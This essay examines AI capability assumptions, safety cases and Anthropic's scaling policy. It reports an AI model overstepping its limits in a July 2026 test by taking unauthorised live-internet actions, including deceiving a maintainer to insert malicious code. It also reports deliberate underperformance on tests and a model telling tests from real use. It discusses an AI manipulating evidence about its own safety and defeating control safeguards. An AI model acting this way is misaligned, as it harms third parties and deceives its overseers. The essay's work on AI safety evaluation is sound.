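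Philosophers and economists have proposed several solutions. One is to limit how bad a score any outcome can receive. If no outcome can score below −1 million, a one-in-a-billion threat can add at most 0.001 to the expected loss. But near that limit, extra deaths hardly change the score, so someone using this method might treat ten billion deaths as barely worse than one billion.

Another rule is to ignore any probability below a threshold, which Stewart calls the de minimis principle. But people can get around the threshold by splitting a risk into smaller ones. If the threshold is one in 100 million, a company could take a thousand separate one-in-a-billion risks and ignore them all, although together they come to one in a million. The company could add them up before applying the threshold, but somebody would have to decide which risks to count together.

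The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the stranger's story should become less believable as the number of victims grows, since very few people could decide the fate of so many others. If only about one person in N could do so, p(N) falls as fast as 1/N and the expected loss stops growing. But someone who reasons this way would also need extraordinary evidence to accept that their choice really did affect a vast number of people.

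Some remote risks cancel out, as in Ord and colleagues' pencil example. Similarly, the stranger might just as easily be planning to punish people who pay. This reply works less well for AI, because there are better reasons to think that releasing a dangerous system would cause a catastrophe than that holding it back would.

Some philosophers accept that tiny probabilities of vast outcomes should sometimes win, partly because this view is hard to reject consistently. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of trades that begins with a guaranteed prize. If each trade multiplies the chance of winning by 0.999 and makes the prize vastly larger, every trade looks worthwhile, but after 10,000 of them the chance of winning is only about 1 in 22,000. Someone who prefers the original prize to the final gamble must either refuse one of the trades or have circular preferences.

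Each of these responses has a drawback, but most disputes about AI don't depend on which is right. Carlsmith's 5 percent, for example, is far higher than the probability that the stranger has magic powers. The mugging becomes a problem when an analyst multiplies a one-in-a-trillion chance that an ability exists by an astronomical loss.

### Matching the rule to the problem

| Features of the problem | Rule they favour |
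|---|---|
| Good evidence about the probabilities, and losses that people can recover from | Expected value |
| Estimates that disagree but stay within a range people can defend | Maxmin expected utility |
| No usable estimate, an unacceptable worst case and little to gain by risking it | Maximin |
| No usable estimate, serious costs on both sides and a fixed list of options | Minimax regret |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which maximin and minimax regret disagree. A lake may be dying, and its death would be a loss of 12. A chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water, a loss of 5. Under maximin, people do nothing, because the treatment might fail and leave them with a loss of 17. Under minimax regret, they treat the lake, because doing nothing could leave them 7 worse off than treating it, while an unnecessary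 or useless treatment would leave them only 5 worse off than doing nothing.

Minimax regret needs a fixed list of options because adding one that nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose the company in the original table could also deploy recklessly, which it would never do, for a payoff of 700 or −20,000. With that option added, holding back has a possible regret of 700 and limits have one of 640, so the company switches from holding back to limits.

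Regulators who don't want to impose any of these rules on developers can set a risk ceiling, a cap on the probability of catastrophe.

Maximin is also the natural rule when an opponent chooses the outcome. Rawls compared his principles of justice to those a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign their place in society. No enemy decides whether the company's AI has a dangerous ability, so the company can put a range of probabilities on that and on whether the AI would use it to do harm. But a hostile AI would choose how to use the ability, so the company should assume the worst about that choice when it estimates how much it could lose.

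## Writing capability assumptions into a safety case

Once a developer has estimated what a system can do and chosen a decision rule, it still has to persuade other people that the system is safe enough to release. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the main arguments it can use. The developer can argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards (inability), that it could not cause one with the existing safeguards (control), or that it could cause one but wouldn't (trustworthiness).

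In the guard's case, the company could argue that the AI couldn't persuade the guard to let it out, that a second lock would keep it in even if it did, or that it would never ask to leave.

| Argument | What it assumes about capability | How it weakens as capability grows |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system falls short of the level needed for harm | The system reaches that level |
| Control | The system can't defeat these particular safeguards | The system thinks of strategies that the testers missed |
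| Trustworthiness | The system can't fool the people testing its behaviour | The system gets better at telling tests from real use |

Trustworthiness arguments depend on assumptions about a system's capabilities as well as its propensities. Their main evidence is good behaviour in tests, and that evidence is much weaker if the system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

Control arguments can allow for a hostile system, but they still need an upper bound on its ability, so they are not worst-case arguments about a superintelligence.

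Clymer and colleagues expect that as AI improves, developers will base their safety arguments first on the AI's inability to cause a catastrophe, then on control measures, and then on the AI's trustworthiness. Eventually developers may defer to AI advisers about whether other AIs are safe, but they would first need to argue that the advisers are trustworthy.

### The cyber-inability template

In 2024 researchers from GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for an inability argument about hacking. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, start with a broad claim and break it into parts that people can test:

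1. **Claim.** Deploying the AI poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This covers both familiar kinds of attack and new ones.
2. **Risk models.** For familiar attacks, the developer chooses combinations of attacker, method and target, beginning with the easiest. In one example, a technical person with no security expertise looks for flaws in critical infrastructure.
3. **Proxy tasks.** The AI attempts hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them.
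4. **Threshold.** With the AI's help, the non-expert must not perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. To set this threshold, researchers need to know how well both kinds of people do without the AI.
5. **Testing.** Testers try to bring out the AI's full ability with better prompts, software tools and extra training on worked examples, and then record its scores.

The second step assumes that an AI that can't help with the easiest attacks can't help with harder ones either. That is reasonable for people, but AI models sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

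Testers may miss some of an AI's abilities, so Goemans and colleagues recommend thresholds conservative enough that a modest improvement after release would not make the AI dangerous. Clymer and colleagues call this a margin of safety, and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. Suppose a harmful attack takes an expert 20 hours, and the AI can reliably do only tasks that take an expert up to one hour. If the length of task it can manage doubles every four months, the margin will last about 17 months. If better tools immediately quadruple that length, the margin will last only about nine months.

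Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail despite its evidence. Testers whose company wants to release the AI may choose tasks it does badly. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the risk models may leave them out. A hostile state may have better training data than the testers and get better performance from the same model.

The AI might also do badly on purpose. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models at the time could do this, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was found to have made deliberate arithmetic mistakes the same year.

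New kinds of attack are harder to deal with because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The template instead relies on the developer noticing such attacks after release, revising the safety case and taking the AI offline if necessary. This part of the inability argument therefore depends on a safeguard. The safeguard could fail if the harm happens too quickly or if the company is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product, and it can't work once anyone can download the model.

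### Why inability arguments expire

Before April 2025, no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A developer would struggle to argue that such a model would help a non-expert less than an apprentice could.

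An inability argument can be very strong for a weak system, but Clymer and colleagues think it will rarely work for an AI that can automate half of all cognitive work, because such an AI would probably have some dangerous abilities. Anthropic described a similar threshold in its 2024 sketches of future safety cases. Once a model does well enough on sabotage tests, its developers can no longer rule out that it is hiding its abilities, even if they have no evidence that it is.

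For a superintelligence, most inability arguments contradict the definition. The exceptions concern abilities with a proven ceiling, such as breaking a one-time pad.

Google DeepMind published an inability argument in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) point out that developers are working to give their models some of these abilities, because a model that understands its situation is more useful. Barrett and colleagues want every inability case to state what behaviour would show that the case no longer holds.

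The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. Their other example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because they define severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion. But the CrowdStrike crash shows that one bad change can get past ordinary checks. If an AI can do severe harm without stealth, proving that it lacks stealth isn't enough to show that it's safe.

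DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the chosen tasks. The reviewers thought the tests only weakly supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities in real use, which is the claim the safety case depends on.

### The July 2026 testing incident

AISI has also gathered evidence for trustworthiness arguments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. But in July 2026, models in one of AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations.

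AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge on simulated networks. To measure the models' full ability, the testers allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

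AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The testers also hadn't told the models to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The first assumption was partly about capability, and the second was about propensity.

AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had targeted real people because it thought they were part of the simulation. It replayed the scenario and repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, and in its reasoning it often wrongly concluded that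 the target was simulated.

Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's own replays, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 percent. Evidence that one model is trustworthy may therefore be a poor guide to whether another is.

The 83 percent figure applies only to replays from a particular point in the original run, so it doesn't show how often a new run would end in an attack. The nine runs also weren't independent, because some agents used material that an earlier agent had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its assigned task.

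Other tests have failed because of a wrong assumption about the environment. Anthropic found four incidents in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

AISI now recommends that testers assume a capable model may act beyond its instructions, and that they limit in advance what it could do. This is a worst-case assumption about the model's propensity, but testers still have to estimate its capability to know which limits will hold.

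### How confident can anyone be in the whole argument?

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as simply true if the evidence supports it, and suggest that later versions attach probabilities. Small doubts add up quickly. If a safety case needs ten independent subclaims to be true and its authors are 99 percent sure of each, they should be only about 90 percent sure of all ten. With twenty subclaims, that falls to about 82 percent.

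| Subclaims needed | 95% sure of each | 99% sure of each | 99.9% sure of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a small part of the template, the claim that a company could respond to a new kind of attack within seven days. The company would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the AI offline. The claim has seven components, including the assumptions that link the evidence to the conclusion. To be 95 percent sure of the claim, the company would need to be about 99.3 percent sure of each component. With less optimistic illustrative figures, including a 60 percent chance of detecting every new attack within a day, the overall confidence is only about 20 percent.

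Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the subclaims are independent. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts, so that ten subclaims with 1 percent doubt each leave at least 90 percent confidence that all ten are true. This minimum holds however the subclaims are related, although Barrett and colleagues say that this method assumes independence too. If all ten were true or false together, confidence would be 99 percent, so the correct figure is between 90 and 99 percent.

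Analysts can model the connections between subclaims with a Bayesian network, or use Dempster–Shafer theory to distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. Both methods require experts to make more judgements. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. This makes the process easier to repeat but doesn't ensure that the estimates are accurate.

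A safety case can also avoid probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score based on how many of the known doubts the case's authors have resolved, such as eight out of ten. This is easy to understand, but either of the two remaining doubts alone could defeat the argument.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, proposes recording each doubt and the response to it, and checking the logic of the argument before estimating any probabilities. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the probabilities mainly for less critical systems. However, a reliable estimate would be most valuable for systems that could cause a catastrophe.

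Multiplying the probabilities of the assumptions can also penalise honesty, because an author who lists twenty assumptions will report less confidence than one who makes the same twenty but mentions only ten. A better way to raise confidence is to add independent arguments for the same conclusion, as physicists did to show that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. But if there is a 3 percent chance that a model is hiding its ability from every test, more tests of the same kind can't raise confidence above 97 percent.

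Ord and colleagues' formula implies that if a safety argument has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and a catastrophe would be 1 percent likely if it were wrong, that doubt adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable limit. For a superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong might be 50 percent, and the same doubt would then add 5 percentage points.

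### Looking for hazards before the system is finished

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe because its developers have looked for problems and not found any. Aircraft are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, not just because the aircraft didn't crash during testing.

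Feakins and colleagues want developers to list hazards first, then remove each one if possible, reduce its likelihood or severity if not, and record who accepts the remaining risk. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, its developers could change its training data, train it to refuse dangerous requests and then add more safeguards. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for listing evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

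Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the older methods don't transfer directly because AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, whereas engineers design an aircraft to a specification. Even a careful list of hazards may therefore leave out an ability that nobody expected.

Decisions during development can still change what a model is able to do. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing selected data before training was an effective safeguard for some publicly available protein models, although further training might undo it. AISI learned this by testing the models, so evidence about development and evidence from testing work best together. The July incident also supports the recommendation by Feakins and colleagues to keep a log of hazards throughout a system's life. With such a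 log, AISI might have reconsidered internet access whenever it tested a more capable model.

### Do safety cases harm judgement?

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that researchers who have to make a safety case for a model will become worse at noticing why it might be unsafe. He also expects companies to release models even when they can't make a good safety case, so their staff will feel pressure to make a bad one look convincing.

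Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect the best evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and employees' views of the danger. Independent experts would review each report and say whether the company had removed anything important.

One objection is that this relieves developers of the burden of proof. Companies can avoid looking for evidence of danger, and readers may take a report that contains little of it as permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, but doubts that anyone would stop them just because they failed to. He thinks they should announce when they can no longer make a convincing safety case, and that they might include an attempted one in the risk report for others to criticise.

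Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to approve a decision they have already made. They argue that a proper safety case should also involve gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair defence of the method, but Greenblatt's prediction is about how companies under commercial pressure will use it. A Redwood Research reader instead doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its authors any more candid.

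Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased, and compare them to defence lawyers, whose bias does less harm because a prosecutor argues the other side. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a "risk case" against each system. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Outside reviewers would also need time and access to the evidence. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, and the reviewers still could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment.

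A newer worry is that AI can now write a convincing safety case that nobody at the company really understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose testing whether the person who approves a system can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would change its conclusion. They have designed the tests but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

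## Setting safeguards when tests cannot settle what a model can do

Developers often have to choose safeguards for a new model before they know whether it has a dangerous ability. They start with quick tests, such as written questions about growing viruses. A model that does badly probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon. If it does well, finding out whether it would be of much practical help can take months of laboratory work.

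### Rule-out tests and thresholds

Rule-out tests, which are meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, supply much of the evidence for an inability argument. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy around such thresholds in September 2023. If a model passed one, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined.

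When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the decision to apply safeguards depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer can release the model without them if the rule requires someone to show that it has crossed the threshold, but not if the developer must first show that it is below. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company put the burden on itself in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This policy applies the worst-case assumption to one ability at a time and accepts good evidence in place of proof.

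Quick tests are better at ruling an ability out than at confirming it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model has an ability. Suppose also that models with the ability do well on a quick test 95 percent of the time, and models without it 60 percent of the time. A bad result lowers the developer's estimate to about 5 percent, but a good one raises it only to about 40 percent. As models learn more facts, those without the ability may also do well 95 percent of the time. A good result then leaves the estimate at 30 percent.

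### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4. In a trial described in the model's system card, people who used Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for requiring them, although it had not determined that the model had done so. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic could still rule out the threshold for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, so it released that model under ASL-2.

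OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and called the decision precautionary.

Both companies needed only good reason to think the probability was above the breakeven point, not a precise estimate. If a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent an expected loss of 200 units when the model has the ability, the breakeven point is 0.5 percent. That is far below the 5 or 30 percent probability that might remain after a test meant to rule the ability out.

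But a company can announce a precaution without applying it everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on conversations with some of the contractors who gave feedback on its models. Around 50,000 people took part. Anthropic later raised its February 2026 rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

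### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, it said thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

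Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act. Its uncertainty weakened the case for action, and American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it expected to need were also more than any single company could put in place. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that its highest standard for protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers could not currently be met.

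Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard if others don't. Version 3.0 also introduces Risk Reports, published every three to six months, which cover abilities, safeguards and the remaining danger together.

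Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, identifies the loss of an implied promise to pause as the main change in the policy. Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The new policy drops that language. It keeps the ASL-3 safeguards but moves stronger protection against theft by governments into its recommendations for the industry.

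### The thresholds in August 2026

The table gives the four thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic's judgements in its August Risk Report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Judgement in August | What Anthropic plans to do by itself |
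|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Treated as crossed | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Not crossed | Apply similar safeguards to more uses |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Risk "low", up from "very low" | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
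| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Not crossed, but with less confidence | Improve security, logging and alignment tests, and get an outside review |

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If AI capabilities, measured by the computing power that would give the same improvement, would normally grow 9-fold in a year, they would have to grow 81-fold in that year.

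For the first part of the research threshold, Anthropic tested whether models could diagnose difficult problems from its past work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company expected that a model able to replace its researchers would solve about 85 percent of these problems. Its best internal system, Model 2, solved 62.8 percent, and Claude Mythos 5 solved 50.3 percent.

Anthropic also estimated the risk from new biological weapons. It gave each hostile group a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying to make one, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and each finished weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of use within a decade. For ten groups, those figures give its overall estimates of about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, given how often states have run such programmes and how often pathogens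 have escaped by accident.

### What happened next

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the research threshold.

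In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, in a filing to American financial regulators, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is based on the models Anthropic expects to build and its overall rate of progress. Version 3.4 allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

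Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy requires a delay mainly in two situations. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models but can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. The company did delay training its next model that month, but Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes that delay as separate and voluntary.

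### From worst-case to probabilistic reasoning?

Anthropic has only partly moved from worst-case to probabilistic assumptions. It still acts as though its models can help people make known biological weapons. For research, it now relies on a forecast, and in its reports it considers abilities, behaviour and safeguards together. But it states most of its conclusions in words rather than probabilities. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, so a reader can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

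Anthropic also simultaneously changed how it judges risk and what it promises to do about it. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to change how it judges risk, but not to drop its promise to stop, because a company can estimate probabilities and still promise to stop above a stated risk ceiling. The case for dropping the promise depends on competition. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

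Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because that could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. A decision from February 2026 shows how this could matter. Crossing an earlier research threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had made the risks of misalignment acceptable. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. For Opus 4, similar doubt had been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. This time Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage, and two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and the requirement.

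Critics say that Anthropic abandoned its commitments. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that the new policy drops unilateral promises to slow down or stop when the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's wider criticisms by listing costly things the company had done for safety, including strict biology filters and the delayed release of Mythos. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments.

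Karnofsky is right about the text, so Anthropic didn't violate its policy as written. But a promise to pause is valuable only if it holds when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened. Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding. The two disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a commitment that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

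Mowshowitz objects to the thresholds themselves, because he expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it and that seems harmless. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and July 2026, and its threshold for new weapons in May. The July revision made clear that a model doesn't cross the research threshold if AI is speeding up research but other factors are slowing progress by as much. The May revision lowered the amount of harm a weapon would have to cause, but narrowed the threshold to models that can replace scarce experts. Not all the changes made the thresholds harder to cross, but thresholds that a company can redefine every few months don't constrain it much.

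The reports have given outsiders much more information. Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it doesn't plan to release, and admitted that a training error had let Mythos Preview's private reasoning affect its rewards in 5.1 percent of training episodes. That makes the reasoning weaker evidence of the model's intentions. Outside reviewers have also disagreed in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". But Anthropic still chooses what to redact and judges its own progress.

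### What carries over to a superintelligence

These cases show that developers may adopt safeguards while still unsure what a model can do, if the safeguards are not too burdensome, and that models can improve before slow tests are finished. Acting on doubt and testing in time would probably both be harder with a superintelligence, because the safeguards would be more burdensome and the system might improve faster.

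The thresholds would be of little use, because a superintelligence would exceed all of them. Developers would instead have to ask whether their safeguards could withstand it.

The precautions of 2025 were also meant mainly to stop people from misusing a model, for example by disguising a request or stealing the model. A misaligned superintelligence, however, could attack the safeguards from the inside. Version 3.4 recognises part of this problem by recommending that developers of models that can automate research consider whether an AI has manipulated the evidence about its own safety. The cases so far give no evidence that developers could detect such manipulation by a system much more capable than they are.

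### Margins, retests and lifting a precaution

A developer that relies on rule-out tests has to decide how far below a threshold a model should be and when to test again. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a margin large enough that a model would still be safe with six times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The 2024 version dropped the fixed margin because nobody could predict abilities precisely enough, and required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements.

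The table shows how long both would last at different rates of progress. The first two rows use the normal and doubled rates from the example above. The last two use the ends of the range Anthropic's August report gave for a runaway acceleration.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Fourfold increase, when a retest is due | Sixfold margin used up | Time left to test and add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
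| 9 times | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 67 days |
| 81 times | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 34 days |
| 1,000 times | 73 days | 95 days | 21 days |
| 10 billion times | 22 days | 28 days | 6 days |

If a test takes two months, a sixfold margin is barely enough at the normal rate and too small at the others. The developer could widen the margin, retest sooner or install the safeguards before the results arrive. Installing them early is the safest option when progress is fast, because it doesn't depend on predicting the rate correctly. Version 3.4 also suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder safeguards.

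All these figures assume that abilities grow smoothly with effective compute. The August report lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale. A model that suddenly gained an ability could cross the whole margin between two tests.

Developers should also say in advance what evidence would let them lift a precaution. A small trial is rarely enough. If 30 novices use a model with its safeguards switched off and none completes a dangerous task, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 novices, all of whom must fail. With millions of users, even 1 percent might be too high, depending on how many of them want to do harm.

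*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, shows what else such evidence would need. The reviewers agreed that the model probably couldn't replace the experts needed to create a new weapon. But Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten specialists, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one biology task had two to ten times as many resources as the model. There was also no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had used its private data to check the conclusion.

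A convincing case for lifting a precaution would therefore combine a large trial, a serious attempt to bring out the model's full ability, and review by independent experts who could see all the results. The case would apply only to the model tested, so the precaution should return by default with the next one. If the model might be underperforming on purpose, the testers would have to rule that out before the trial could justify lifting the precaution.

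## What overly cautious capability assumptions cost

An assumption about what an AI can do does no harm until somebody acts on it. A company that assumes its AI could talk any guard into releasing it might add a second lock, which is cheap. Or it might never switch the AI on and lose all the benefits the AI would have provided. The assumption is overly cautious if the precautions it leads to are expected to do more harm, including lost benefits, than they prevent.

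Suppose there is a probability p that an AI has some ability, and the expected loss is L if it does. A precaution that costs C and prevents a share r of that loss costs more than it saves when

C > p × r × L

If p is 1 percent, L is 10,000 and the precaution prevents half the loss, the precaution is worth up to 50. An assumption can therefore turn out to be false without having been overly cautious, as when a driver wears a seat belt for life and never crashes. A true assumption can also lead to wasted money. If the AI can persuade any guard, paying to train the guard prevents none of the loss, so r is zero.

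### Where the costs come from

If a superintelligence could do a lot of good, the worst effect of too much caution is that the good comes late or never. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, gives education as an example. Even before the pandemic, about 57 percent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read a simple text, and AI tutors might help. But nobody knows how much of that help would require a superintelligence. The paper also cites airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. Researchers could check the effect on safety against decades of accident records, but no such records exist for superintelligence.

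Caution can also lead researchers to focus on powers that no system has. They may spend years on safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary or impossible to build, and Sarma and colleagues add that the money could have gone to present problems. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety research has been wasted this way. Some of the spending is useful either way, such as hiring people who can test AI systems.

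A developer may reject a workable safeguard because it would not stop an omnipotent system. Shah and colleagues describe a form of oversight in which two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. They think such methods could work on an AI moderately more capable than its overseers, even if they would fail against a superintelligence. A developer who rejects them for that reason loses protection in the meantime, and perhaps also a trustworthy AI that could have helped to align its successor. This harm is plausible, but it is supported by argument rather than by documented cases of companies turning down good safeguards.

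Some precautions withhold a useful function. An AI that finds software flaws helps both those who fix them and those who exploit them. Shah and colleagues warn that removing a dangerous ability may damage too many good uses to be practical. The evidence is better here, because a developer can test a model with and without the ability.

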